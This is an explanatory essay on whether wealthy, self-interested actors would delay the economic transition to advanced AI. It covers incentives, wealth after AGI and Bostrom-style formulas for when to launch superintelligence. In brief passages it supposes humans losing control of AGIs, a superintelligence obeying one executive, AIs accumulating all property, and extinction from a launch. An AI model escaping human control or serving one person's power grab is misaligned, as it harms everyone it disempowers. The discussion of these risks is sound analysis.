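# Whether greedy actors would keep the present economy running as long as possible under advanced AI

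## The argument and its premises

Artificial intelligence may come to do most of the work that people now do for pay. Nobody knows what kind of economy would follow, and some people doubt that a new one will arrive as soon as the technology allows. They argue that the rich and powerful benefit most from the present economy, so they will use their influence to keep it going for as long as they can, even once machines could provide for nearly everyone cheaply.

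The argument has no standard text and appears in pieces, mostly in forum posts and their comments. One of the fuller versions is in the comments on *The UBI dystopia*, a post on the forum LessWrong about universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone, whether or not they work). A commenter there accepts that technology could let 99% of humanity live in luxury, perhaps already today, but says it won't happen because the top 1% "have a ridiculous amount of gravity and will always veto that". The same commenter expects the major economies to have a basic income, but only one just above the poverty line, meant to stop the unemployed from revolting. Elsewhere in the thread, someone offers a motive, saying that billionaires who could already buy anything go on earning because "capitalists play the game of making the most money".

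A commenter on *Post-scarcity is bullshit*, a post about whether abundance would end competition and status-seeking, was more tentative, writing "I suspect the culture of elites with leverage over AI doesn't want this". The commenter still thought a much better society was possible if researchers could build a wise AI that did not answer only to small groups.

These are passing remarks, and the veto in particular is asserted without argument. Whether it would hold depends on several separate factors, which a few basic terms help to distinguish.

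### The basic terms

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* defines labour as mental or physical human effort that produces something of value. Capital goods are things people have built for use in production, such as factories, data centres and software, and "capital" also includes the money that can pay for them. At present, capital and labour depend on each other. A warehouse can't ship anything without staff, so its owner pays wages, which are how most people get a share of what the economy produces. AI makes capital an increasingly general substitute for labour, so a firm that used to pay for clerks' time can pay for computing instead.

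Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do for pay. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. *The apocalypse is near* describes it as doing every task humans do today "much better, faster, and cheaper", along with things nobody can list in advance. The difference matters because AGI could fit into the existing economy as very cheap labor, while a superintelligence might also disrupt property and government.

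Economists use "rent" to mean income from controlling something other people need, beyond what it costs to supply. Land is the old example. When a city builds a station nearby, the landlord can charge more without having done anything. A commenter in the basic income thread gives a modern example, saying that housing rents within commuting distance of a US military base never fall below the housing allowance the military gives its members.

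The "economic game" means the present system of private property, markets, wages and money, in which wealth buys goods, influence and status. The transition is the change from an economy that runs on human work to one in which AI does most or all of the work. A greedy actor is a person or institution that seeks its own wealth, power or status and cares little about anyone else.

### The four steps

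With those terms, the argument goes like this:

1. Greedy actors do well in the economic game.
2. Its end would cost them more than it gives them.
3. They can influence when and how it ends.
4. So they will prolong it.

The first premise describes how greedy actors are doing today. It is easy to grant, at least for the influential ones, because a greedy person who does badly has little influence.

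Premise 2 is about what greedy actors want, and it doesn't follow from premise 1. Someone who profits from the present economy may be glad to move to one that offers larger profits. If AI multiplies the returns on capital, owners of capital could gain the most from the transition.

Premise 3 is about power. Its use of "they" is a problem because the people who want delay may not be the people who can bring it about. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* points out that governments will have many chances to intervene before superintelligence arrives, and might demand that AIs obey the state over the company that built them. Or power might be spread across so many companies and institutions that no coalition of them could overthrow a government. In either case, a supermarket heir who wants delay could have no say in the matter, while the head of an AI company, who has a great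 deal of influence, wants to go faster.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from the premises to the conclusion. Even if every greedy actor wants delay and together they could get it, each still has to act, and they face a collective action problem, in which all members of a group would gain from restraint but each gains more by breaking it. In the comments on *We're all in this together*, a post about who would benefit from safe AI, one person compares this to flying to Bali. The traveller would not sacrifice millions of people to climate change for a holiday, but she goes because her flight makes almost no difference to the climate. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes an AI engineer in the same position, who thinks the technology will probably kill everyone but takes the salary because quitting would barely change the odds.

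Describing one percent of humanity as having a veto hides how hard it would be for them to act together. A veto belongs to a single body, but one percent of humanity is about 80 million people, who own competing businesses in rival countries. Groups sometimes overcome such problems, usually by giving someone the power to punish members who don't cooperate, but then the argument needs a further premise about who would hold that power.

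### Three claims that people run together

"They will keep the game going" can mean at least three things.

The claim that greedy actors would keep the present economy running as long as possible can mean that they will hold back AGI itself. For example, the owner of a staffing agency might fund a campaign for an international ban on AGI research because he takes a cut of his temps' wages.

The claim can also mean that greedy actors will let AGI come but keep property, prices and profit. For example, a drug company could use AGI to design a medicine and robots to make it for pennies a dose, then use its patent to charge hundreds of dollars. This is artificial scarcity, in which law or force keeps something scarce that could be cheap for everyone. The writer Peter Frase has imagined a whole society that runs on it.

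The claim can also mean that greedy actors will keep ordinary people employed, paid or alive. For example, the LessWrong commenter predicted a thin basic income, with the owners accepting a tax so that the unemployed don't revolt.

The drug company's owner has no reason to hold back AGI, which removes most of the cost of the laboratory and the factory, or to keep employees, whose wages come out of profit. The owner wants to preserve only some parts of the present economy, namely the patent, a court to enforce it and buyers who can pay.

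Those buyers need not be the general public. Another commenter in the basic income thread describes owners of AGI who farm to feed thousands instead of billions and trade the food for extravagant goods made in each other's robotic factories. Property and trade survive in that world, but most of humanity has no part in them. The commenter's opponent replied that "capitalists need customers" because the very rich "use money to score their status games" and can't score without selling something. That may be right, but greed alone doesn't establish it. Anyone who argues that the owners' greed will keep everyone else safe has to add this premise about where demand comes from.

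Of the three, the claim that greedy actors will hold back AGI fits worst with what rich people are visibly doing. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI, capitalism, and the x-risk* reports that some of the most powerful industrialists and companies are spending enormous sums to make AI more capable and more autonomous, while acknowledging that it could wipe out humanity. They might still prefer to stop if they could all stop at once, but their spending makes the argument less plausible as a prediction about when AGI will arrive than as one about patents and prices.

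A person can want the present economy to continue without being greedy, so acting to preserve it is poor evidence of greed. Commenters on *We're all in this together* call for a worldwide ban on AGI because they expect it to kill people, and some of them want to pursue other routes to greater intelligence in the meantime. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends keeping markets and democratic institutions far into the future for the public's benefit. It argues that markets would continue to aggregate information and allocate goods efficiently, and that democracies would continue to correct errors and commit to peaceful redistribution.

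### To continue or to change

An actor with some control over the timing of the transition should compare the value of changing now with the value of another year of the present order plus the option to change later. Changing now is probably irreversible, since nobody has a plan for undoing the creation of a superintelligence, while an actor who waits a year may face the same choice again. Premise 2 seems to make a slightly different comparison, between the world before the transition and the world after it.

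Let *w* be what the extra year is worth to the actor, *C* the value of changing now, *C′* the value of changing a year from now, and *d* the chance of dying in between. An actor who means to change next year does better to wait if

*w* + (1 − *d*) × *C′* > *C*

If the change is worth as much next year as it is today, this simplifies to *w* > *d* × *C*. The year has to be worth more than the chance of missing out on the change multiplied by the change's value.

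Suppose an elderly billionaire has a 4% chance of dying in the coming year and values one good year at one point. If life after the transition is worth 20 points, waiting a year gains 1 point for an expected loss of 0.8, so the billionaire waits. If the transition brings a cure for ageing and life after it is worth 1,000 points, waiting still gains 1 point but the expected loss is 40, so an equally greedy billionaire should want the transition sooner.

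In the 20-point case, the billionaire may well expect the new world to be better than the old one, but waits anyway because a year's delay does so little harm. For premise 2, this means that greedy actors can want to prolong the present economy even if its end would be good for them. They can also want to end it quickly while it is going very well.

Most of the disagreement is then about the sizes of these quantities. One is what wealth will be worth after the transition. The alignment researcher Tamsin Leake, who wrote *We're all in this together*, holds that money and power do nothing after superintelligence, and several commenters flatly disagree. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) doubts that humanity would, by default, be able to live off what it owns while contributing little to a competitive AI economy. If that doubt is right, today's owners have more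 to lose than they may think. Another complication is rank, a positional good that people value because others have less of it. An owner could become far richer in goods and still feel the transition as a loss.

The transition could also kill the actor. The *Jacobin* piece cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine learning researchers put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. A risk of that size lowers *C*. If another year of safety research would reduce the risk, *C′* is higher than *C*, and even someone who dislikes the present order has a reason to wait.

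Remaining lifespan can also be a reason either to prolong the present economy or to rush towards superintelligence. A commenter on Leake's post imagines being too old to expect any benefit from a well-behaved superintelligence. Such a person would care only about the years before it arrives, so it would make sense to spend them making money. Someone replied that very few people who shape AI are in that position: "It's not like Sam Altman is 70." But an old person who expects to live to see superintelligence, and expects it to extend their life, has the strongest reason to rush.

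The formula also assumes that the actor can get the extra year by choosing to wait. If a competitor is going to build the technology anyway, waiting is much less attractive, because the competitor would then set the terms of the transition.

### Greedy actors and real owners

The greedy actor is a modelling assumption, and real owners, executives and officials fit it to different degrees. *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* predicts that people who get AI to do what they want will use it mainly to raise their own consumption, not for broad aims such as maximising pleasure in the universe. This ordinary selfishness is much milder than indifference to whether other people eat. *Making Sense of the Death Race* qualifies its account of the well-paid engineer by warning that simple game theory often gets real psychology wrong, though it may hold "a grain of truth".

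Greedy people do not all have an interest in preserving the present economy. The argument depends on incumbents, people whose income or power depends on the current arrangement, and not every rich person is one. An investor who thinks AI will ruin a chain of call centres can sell those shares and buy shares in a chipmaker. The executive who runs the call centres cannot trade away the job like this, nor can a government minister. If greed does produce resistance to the transition, it may come less from the very rich, who can move their wealth, than from people whose position is tied to a particular firm or office.

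## Whether wealth keeps its value after the transition

Premise 2, that greedy actors would lose more than they gain from the end of the economic game, depends largely on what their wealth and rank would be worth afterwards. Someone with a billion dollars has a reason to delay the transition and enjoy the money first if it would buy nothing afterwards, but should be impatient for the transition if the money would grow a thousandfold. People who have thought hard about this disagree so widely that their views imply opposite strategies for a greedy actor.

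### If money stops mattering

Tamsin Leake expects the long-run future to depend almost entirely on whether engineers learn how to make a superintelligence share human aims before they learn how to build one. Leake expects utopia for everyone if they do and death for everyone if they don't. The head of OpenAI wouldn't fare noticeably better than anyone else in either case. On this view, the only lasting use of money and position is to influence which problem people solve first, and Leake thought there were at most about five years left to do so.

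In the earlier formula, *w* > *d* × *C*, Leake's view implies that *C*, the value of changing now, is the same for a billionaire and the billionaire's driver. But *w*, the value of another year of the present order, is much higher for the billionaire, so the richer someone is, the more reason they have to wait.

The argument for prolonging the present economy fits this picture of the future best, but even here it is weaker than it looks. Someone who mainly wants comfort and pleasure should want utopia as soon as it is safe, even if everyone else gets it too. Someone who would rather be rich among poorer people than one of eight billion equals in paradise should want to delay it. Leake doesn't describe the leaders of AI companies that way, and thinks they are confused about their own interests.

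The blogger Scott Alexander weighs the possibilities in nearly the same way. His *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026) is addressed to well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear they have only a few years left to get rich. Alexander sees a "vast ocean of total annihilation" and a "vast continent of infinite post-scarcity", with a "tiny shoreline" between them on which a few oligarchs own everything. He thinks the losers would do fine even on the shoreline, because some of the oligarchs give money away. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged 10% of his wealth, so Alexander concludes that the worst case is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. One LessWrong commenter objected that this argument relies too much on the rich staying generous to distant strangers, when superintelligence is likely to change the culture that makes them generous.

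### If capital replaces labour

L Rudolf L's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that money will buy more than it ever has. At present, rich people often struggle to turn money into results, because results take talented people, who are rare, hard to recognise and often more attached to their work than to their pay. The essay's example is Blue Origin, the rocket company Jeff Bezos started in 2000, when he had a fortune of $4.7 billion. SpaceX started two years later and far surpassed it, though a commenter denies that SpaceX ever had less money, which weakens the example somewhat. With advanced AI, anyone with enough computers could make as many copies as they liked of an AI that was brilliant at research, and the copies would do dull work without complaint.

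The same change closes the usual ways for people without money to make it. A founder with a good idea would have to compete with an investment fund that runs hundreds of start-ups staffed by AI. The wealthy would keep their lead, and in later generations a person's status might come from having an uncle who once worked at OpenAI. Rudolf L doesn't expect politics to undo this, because large falls in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and plague. Most people might still live well. Rudolf L calculates that if American billionaires became about 70,000 times richer, 1% of their wealth would give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. An economy that doubled every three months would grow that much in four years.

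*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel (2025), starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that, without strong redistribution, the rich pull ever further ahead because they save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past. As capital accumulates, each addition earns less, just as a third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands. Workers earn more because labor is now scarce relative to capital.

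The strength of this brake depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap labour for capital when the relative price of the two changes. Accumulating capital shrinks the share of income that goes to its owners if the elasticity is below one, and increases it if the elasticity is above one. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, notes that most estimates put it well below one. Trammell and Patel accept this for the present, but expect robots and AI to become good enough substitutes for workers that the brake fails. The owners' share of income, historically between 20% and 40% in rich countries, would then climb towards 100%.

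Income would become at least as unequal as wealth is now. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. Stock ownership is even more concentrated. The richest 1% of American households hold 54% of the publicly traded stock owned by households, and the poorer half hold 1%. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for income could be 0.95 after full automation. The highest on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

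Wealth rankings would still change somewhat. Suppose capital earns 20% a year, and two heirs start with equal fortunes. One reinvests 90% of the income and the other 60%, so their fortunes grow at 18% and 12% a year. After fifty years the first is almost fourteen times as rich as the second. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition and saved the most afterwards. In Patel's summary, the galaxies end up with the descendants of "the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors".

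A greedy actor who believes this should want the transition to come when their position is strongest. For someone at the top who holds the right assets, that may be now, since each further year of ordinary capitalism gives rivals another chance to overtake them. Someone in five-hundredth place wants more time to climb. Trammell and Patel advise such people to take unusually large risks, since they have no other hope of catching up, even though they will probably go bust.

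People whose assets may lose value in the transition also have a reason to want delay. An ordinary house in Kansas City doesn't help make robots or computers, and much of its value comes from being near other people, which may matter less. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, where there is at least room for solar panels. But it is hard to know in advance which assets will do well, and even the founder of an AI company can't be sure of ending up among the richest. Trammell and Patel point out that most of the gains from railways went to people who bought and sold the goods that railways carried, and little went to the railways' engineers and owners. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, his reply to Rudolf L, Alexander warns that the chipmaker Nvidia does purely intellectual work, which a superintelligence could replace.

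### If wealth survives but changes hands

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, replied to Rudolf L that saving money to spend after AGI is a bad plan even if money still exists by then. The new economy might run on commands instead of prices. Humans might lose control of the AGIs, or fight a war over them. The people in charge might have their AGIs share wealth out more equally, or they might reward their friends, so that a person's share depended on being in favor with whoever led the AGI project. In all of these cases, money saved before the transition might not keep its value.

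The LessWrong post *on owning galaxies* (2026) argues that property rights have only ever been as strong as the force behind them. For example, the Aztecs had a great deal of gold, and the Spanish took it. If a chief executive had a superintelligence that obeyed him personally, it's hard to imagine him stepping down because a board document required it.

Trammell and Patel's essay drew similar criticism. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital* (2026), agrees that their conclusion follows from their premises by "basic math", but doesn't think a world with those premises could last. He argues that if AIs are allowed to own property, the ones that invest best will end up with all of it, and if they aren't, it becomes hard for them to do business at all. *AI and the Human Condition*, from the technology newsletter Stratechery, calls it odd that AI could become so capable and still be subject to property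 law as people understood it in 2025.

Alexander argued in the comments on the galaxies post that money might survive, and his reasoning is close to the argument that greedy actors would prolong the present economy. He expects that, if things go well, AIs will follow a written specification, as they do now. Anyone who wanted to change it to serve one man would have to get past researchers, shareholders and the government. Policy-makers would then ask their AIs how to reach the far future safely, and future institutions would develop from today's. Money might keep its value partly because the people in charge "are rich people who are invested in propping up the current social order", and partly because nobody would have time to organise a revolution.

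In Alexander's scenario, though, the rich carry the current order through the transition, so they have no need to postpone it. But another commenter pointed out that barbarian lords replaced the Roman patricians and industrialists replaced the landed gentry, so a committee that controlled the AIs might similarly push the shareholders aside. Alexander replied that such a committee would probably include some of the biggest shareholders. That gives less reassurance to other wealthy people, such as a property developer in Dallas, than to those shareholders.

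A greedy person's best strategy depends on how close they are to controlling AGI. The developer should want delay, since anything might happen to their fortune after the transition. Someone with a chance of running the AGI project should try to get control of it, and might want the transition sooner if control is within reach. Kokotajlo notes that influence is still cheap. He guesses that people are spending billions of dollars to shape how AGI develops, while savings that might last through the transition total something like a hundred trillion. On those figures, a greedy actor would do better to buy influence now than to hold on to shares.

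The argument that greedy actors would prolong the present economy works only if they expect the transition to make their wealth useless or transfer it to someone else, and expect that they can't prevent this by taking control themselves. Owners who expect to keep their wealth and see it grow have no such reason to delay.

### What a fortune could still buy

Keeping a fortune does little for an owner who already has everything they want. Kokotajlo expects that after AGI people could buy planets for about what houses cost now, and asks what anyone could do with a whole planet that they couldn't do with half of one. On that view, someone who lives in a cheap flat today to save half their income gives up a lot of comfort to own a whole planet later instead of half of one.

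The strength of this point depends on how quickly satisfaction levels off as consumption rises. Let *c* be someone's consumption, measured in multiples of a comfortable income today. If satisfaction is 1 − 1/*c*, a person who consumes a thousand times that income is at 0.999 out of 1, and doubling their consumption adds only 0.0005. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of *c*, every doubling adds the same amount, however rich the person already is. Billionaires could lose nearly all their wealth in the transition and hardly notice under the first formula, provided the new economy was rich enough, but under the logarithmic one they would have good reason to fight over shares of that economy.

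One LessWrong commenter disagrees with Kokotajlo about what planets are for, and thinks buyers would turn them into computing power attached to their own minds rather than use them as holiday homes. The commenter argues that people can now use intelligence to make money but can't do much of the reverse, whereas after AGI money could buy intelligence, energy and willpower. Those who improved themselves first could then improve faster, until nobody else could catch up. Another commenter said that more resources might buy a longer life. Kokotajlo conceded that if lifespan depended on wealth and the state didn't guarantee it, a planet would be worth almost twice as much as half a planet.

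Money can also buy safety. Mowshowitz says he would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth, and freedom from ageing and death, in a world where other people owned galaxies. A reader quoted this back and signed it "Man About To Be Killed By His Galactic Neighbors". The joke's serious point is that enough wealth turns into power over other people, which Mowshowitz accepts elsewhere in the piece. Someone who had all the goods they could enjoy might still want to be no weaker than their neighbours. That gives even a satisfied billionaire a reason to worry about how the transition distributes wealth, but not a reason to keep the present economy in particular.

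### Money as a score

Some goods stay scarce however much machines can make. Trammell and Patel imagine quadrillionaires bidding for the world's most beautiful beach, and Alexander expects land on Earth and authentic old art to soar in price. Whether a buyer can get these positional goods depends on their share of all wealth. If everyone becomes a thousand times richer and there is still one best beach, its price rises about a thousandfold and the same person gets it.

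Someone who cared only about rank would ignore the promised abundance and ask where they would stand afterwards. Such people at the top would be happy if ranks froze, but they would lose the only thing they cared about if everyone became equal. That possibility is the best argument for premise 2. However, Alexander suggests that an aligned superintelligence could let the wealthy enjoy their relative status for a generation or two before levelling it, so that they wouldn't feel robbed.

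If the very rich use money to keep score, as the commenter in the basic income thread argued, they need only rivals and a measure that the rivals accept. A few dozen people could supply both, so the rich would not need the rest of humanity to look down on. Alexander pictures the rich living in a simulation of their own "with nothing to do except compliment each other on how rich they are, forever". He also pictures plutocrats as god-kings of separate planets who need subjects and compete to attract them by offering better living conditions.

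Stratechery's account of envy suggests that the few dozen might be enough. Its author grew up in a small Wisconsin town and first flew at about ten, which brought status because many friends had never flown. Social media now shows everyone strangers on private jets, and the author thinks this is why people can feel worse off while they get richer. If people compare themselves with those they can see, billionaires will mostly compare themselves with other billionaires. However, this is one person's experience, and it is weak evidence about people who enjoy fame or deference, because they need a public.

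Even rich people who care about rank don't need the public to be poor. Alexander makes fun of the ambition to own "a moon 20% bigger than the rest of us", but someone could achieve it in a world where everyone else had a moon. Rank requires a difference in wealth, which can exist at any level of comfort. So rich people who care about rank have a reason to keep some kind of ranking, with themselves near the top, but no particular reason to keep other people working for wages.

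### What the richest people own and say

Elon Musk expects money to become irrelevant. In June 2026, after SpaceX listed its shares and made him the first trillionaire, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'* that Musk thinks AI and robots will produce goods faster than the supply of money grows, so prices will fall and eventually nobody will need currency. Musk has also told people not to bother saving for retirement, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*. Arise TV's *Elon Musk Predicts Money Will Be Irrelevant In 2036* covers an interview in which he predicted that this would happen in about a decade.

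The economic argument that abundance would make money worthless is weak. Falling prices make each dollar buy more, which is a reason to hold dollars. Money would lose its use only if nearly everything became free, and beachfront land never will. Rudolf L adds that as long as many separate parties trade, they will probably need prices to judge what is scarce.

Even if Musk is right, he may not have much to lose. He told an interviewer that his fortune was only a percentage of some companies he had built. If those companies make the robots, a large stake in them could still bring influence in a world without money, as long as people respected the ownership. His statements are also poor evidence of what he expects, since promising abundance from robots helps to sell shares in a company that makes them. He wants 80% of Tesla's value to come from its humanoid robot, which has had repeated production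 delays.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once favoured a basic income and now talks about "collective ownership", which sounds more like a plan to spread property than a prediction that it will disappear. Ioana Marinescu, an economist whom Rogelberg quotes, worries that the winners from AI will ask why they should pay for other people's problems.

Investors' requests are more informative. OpenAI used to cap its investors' profits at up to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to a nonprofit. When the company was planning a new structure at the end of 2024, one investor quoted by Alexander said there was "a lot of talk" about removing the cap. Anyone who wanted more than a hundredfold return presumably did not expect money to become useless once OpenAI succeeded.

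Billionaires as a class hold much of their wealth outside AI. *There are now a record 3,300 billionaires in the world* (Hong, 2026) reports figures from the Swiss bank UBS, which puts their combined wealth at $19.7 trillion. UBS counts 440 "moonshot billionaires", who back risky new technologies and together hold $5.6 trillion. AI accounts for nearly 40% of that, or about $2.2 trillion, which is roughly 11% of all billionaire wealth. AI's true share is probably higher, because other billionaires also own shares in technology companies. Still, many rich people have their money elsewhere and might do badly if AI investors gained a permanent lead.

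The fortunes at the very top are different. *10 Orang Terkaya di Dunia Desember 2026, Jensen Huang Terdepak* (Noveliana, 2026) gives the *Forbes* list of the ten richest people for December 2026, which starts with Musk at $890 billion, Bezos at $377 billion, and the Google founders Larry Page at $244 billion and Sergey Brin at $225 billion. Eight of the ten owe most of their fortunes to companies that build AI and robots or supply the computing they run on. The exceptions are the investor Warren Buffett and Rob Walton, an heir to the Walmart supermarket fortune.

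These shares are also claims on the old economy. Amazon's cloud-computing revenue rose 39% in the third quarter, but its parcel business relies on customers with jobs. Its founder could therefore both gain and lose from the transition, and can't easily separate the two. AI hasn't made anyone's rank secure either. Walton entered the top ten that month in place of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, while Larry Ellison lost $22 billion as shares in his software company, Oracle, fell.

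The wealth of moonshot billionaires has grown by 19.3% a year since 2020, more than twice the rate for billionaires overall. A billionaire who mainly wants to keep their place on the list therefore has a reason to copy them. When UBS asked 111 billionaires about their plans for the next 15 years, nearly three-quarters said they would put more into moonshot ventures, and only 1% planned to cut back.

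## When a comfortable person would want superintelligence to arrive

A greedy actor has their life at stake in the transition as well as their wealth. Superintelligence might kill them, or it might cure ageing and let them live for centuries. Someone who cares mainly about their own life has to compare the chance that superintelligence kills them with the chance of dying of something else while they wait for it.

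The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes this comparison in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. He considers the whole world's population, but he measures each person's potential gain by the length and quality of that person's own life, so the same calculation works for a single selfish individual.

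### A gamble for 1,400 years

Bostrom starts by comparing launching superintelligence today with never launching it. He assumes the average person would live another 40 years without it, roughly the gap between global life expectancy and the median age. If it is launched, he assumes medicine would hold everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and someone who faced that rate indefinitely would live another 1,400 years on average.

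If launching has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. Bostrom likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. Refusing it is also fatal, only more slowly.

The threshold depends on how much superintelligence would extend life. If it raised life expectancy to only 60 years, the same calculation would give a threshold of 33%. Ordinary risk aversion also lowers the threshold, but only slightly. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once, which suggests that they value the thousandth extra year less than the tenth. Bostrom draws on health economics to make the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, which lowers the threshold from 97% to 93%.

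Superintelligence can also be launched later, which gives researchers time to make the launch safer. A person with a good chance of living to see that safer launch shouldn't accept a 97% risk today.

### When to stop waiting

Bostrom's appendices give formulas for the best launch date when the risk falls steadily over time. They lead to a simple rule for when to stop waiting, which uses these quantities:

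- *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the person's yearly death rates before and after a successful launch.
- *r* is the discount rate, or how much less the person cares about a year of life for each year that it lies in the future.
- *k* is the yearly rate at which the risk from AI falls.
- *q*₀/*q*₁ is the quality of the person's life now relative to life afterwards.

A successful launch is worth *V* = *q*₁/(*m*₁ + *r*), the discounted value of all the years that follow. If the risk is currently *p*, launching now is worth (1 − *p*)*V*. Waiting brings in *q*₀ a year from ordinary life and *kpV* a year from the fall in risk. It costs (*m*₀ + *r*)(1 − *p*)*V* a year, because the person may die first and because the prize is further away. The gains equal the cost when the risk reaches

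*p*\* = [(*m*₀ + *r*) − (*q*₀/*q*₁)(*m*₁ + *r*)] / (*m*₀ + *r* + *k*)

and the person should launch at that point. This is the same threshold that Bostrom derives in his appendix on quality of life. It is also the earlier comparison between *w* and *d* × *C*, with the benefit of safety research added. If the risk starts at *p*₀, the wait is ln(*p*₀/*p*\*)/*k* years.

The table applies the rule to several people. In each case the risk starts at 50% and falls at 10% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and a successful launch brings a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

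| Years left without superintelligence | Life now, compared with life afterwards | Launch when risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Equally good | 16% | 11.6 years |
| 40 | A tenth as good | 34% | 4 years |
| 25 | Equally good | 23% | 7.7 years |
| 8 | Equally good | 49% | 3 months |
| 40 | Twice as good | No level is low enough | Forever |
| 8 | Twice as good | 37% | 3 years |

Faster safety research can lengthen or shorten the best delay. Suppose the person in the first row doesn't discount the future. If the risk falls at 1% a year, they should launch at once, because waiting achieves so little. If it falls at 10% a year, they should wait about nine and a half years. If it falls at 50% a year, they should wait about five years, since most of the danger has gone by then. Bostrom finds the same pattern across a wide range of cases. The best delay is usually less than ten years,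 and it becomes very long only if the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

Impatience can lengthen or shorten the wait a person would choose. Without discounting, the people in the first two rows would both wait a little over nine years. A discount rate of 3% lengthens the first person's wait to 11.6 years and cuts the second's to 4. For someone who is already comfortable, superintelligence mainly offers extra years in the distant future, which an impatient person doesn't value much. By contrast, someone who is miserable could have a better life almost immediately.

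Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady pace. He expects it to improve fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means getting to AGI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. A selfish person who followed it would oppose a ban on AGI research, like the one the staffing agency's owner wanted, but would support a pause before deployment. The agency would survive a little longer only because AI that could replace its temps was still being tested.

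### Comfort as a reason for delay

Bostrom's view of who should want superintelligence sooner comes close to the argument that greedy actors would prolong the present economy. He writes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want it earlier than those who are "comparatively satisfied and secure in the status quo". The poor and miserable have less to lose and more to gain, while the old and sick may not live long enough for a safer launch.

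Comfort makes a person want to wait longer, but the effect is fairly small. In the table, the comfortable person with 40 years left waits less than eight years longer than the one whose life is a tenth as good as it could be, and both want superintelligence well within their own lifetimes. Comfort by itself is a reason to wait while other people's research makes the launch safer, but not to keep the present economy going for as long as possible.

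Someone who wants to keep the present economy running as long as possible belongs in the fifth row, where no level of risk is low enough to justify launching superintelligence. For a person with 40 years left and a 3% discount rate, this requires a present life about 1.8 times as good as life after a successful launch. For someone with eight years left, it must be about five times as good. If the person with 40 years left doesn't discount the future at all, their present life must be 35 times as good, because life after a successful launch would be 35 times as long.

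An owner might prefer the present by such a margin, even to a world without disease, if they expect to lose their fortune, or if they care about rank and expect to lose that. The case for indefinite delay is therefore strongest for people who are impatient, expect to live several more decades, and think the transition would take away what they most enjoy. An example is a 45-year-old heir who loves being the richest person in town and rarely thinks beyond the next decade.

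Bostrom also allows, in a footnote, that glory, profit or influence might lead some comfortable people to speed up AGI, and he notes elsewhere that those who take part in a successful launch could gain far more than everyone else. An AI company's founder may think that life after the transition would be ten times as good as today if the company led it (the second row of the table), but only as good as today if it didn't (the first row). That founder would want an early launch, provided the company carried it out.

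In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom describes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as highly motivated to press on, probably more by glory and ambition than by money. This is one critic's reading of Amodei's character, but it fits the footnote. Someone who wants to be the one who brings in the new age gains nothing from a delay that lets somebody else do it.

### Age as a reason for haste

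The richest people and the most powerful politicians can expect to live for very different lengths of time. Of those on the *Forbes* list for December 2026, Elon Musk is 55, Jeff Bezos is 62, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin are both 53. Warren Buffett is 96 and Rob Walton is 82. Some people who run AI projects are younger than any of them, including Sam Altman, who is 41, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who is 42. Political leaders tend to be older, with Donald Trump at 80, Vladimir Putin at 74 and Xi Jinping at 73.

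An American man of 55 can expect to live about another 25 years, and a man of 80 about eight. If both are as comfortable now as they would be after superintelligence arrives, the 55-year-old should wait 7.7 years to launch it and the 80-year-old only three months. The 80-year-old should launch even with an almost 50% chance that it kills him. Age can therefore matter more than comfort, and a rich old man may have more reason to hurry than a poor young one.

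So different people have two of the motives for delay. Buffett's and Walton's fortunes depend relatively little on AI, so they might have reason to fear for their wealth, but they would also lose most by waiting for a cure for ageing. The heads of the AI companies have decades left and could wait longer for a cure, but they stand to gain the most wealth and influence from the transition.

Politicians must also consider that they may lose office. Suppose an 80-year-old ruler expects life without power to be only half as good as life with it. By the last row of the table, the ruler should want to wait three years. Even someone who loves power that much should prefer to give it up for centuries of health, because they will soon die and lose it anyway.

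These figures assume that a person's chance of dying stays the same every year, whereas real death rates start low and rise with age. A healthy 40-year-old American has well under a 1% chance of dying in the coming year, compared with the 2.5% that the table assumes. For people of that age, the first few years of delay carry less risk of death than the table implies, so they should want to wait longer.

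The figures also assume that the cure arrives on launch day. If it took five years to reach patients, the comfortable person with eight years left would have about an even chance of living to receive it. Their threshold would fall from 49% to 40%, and their wait would grow from three months to just over two years.

Not all old people want to gamble for more time, either. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. As he says, this is evidence that people still value life when they are old and ill, but people who won't give up more than a month might also refuse a launch with a 49% chance of killing them.

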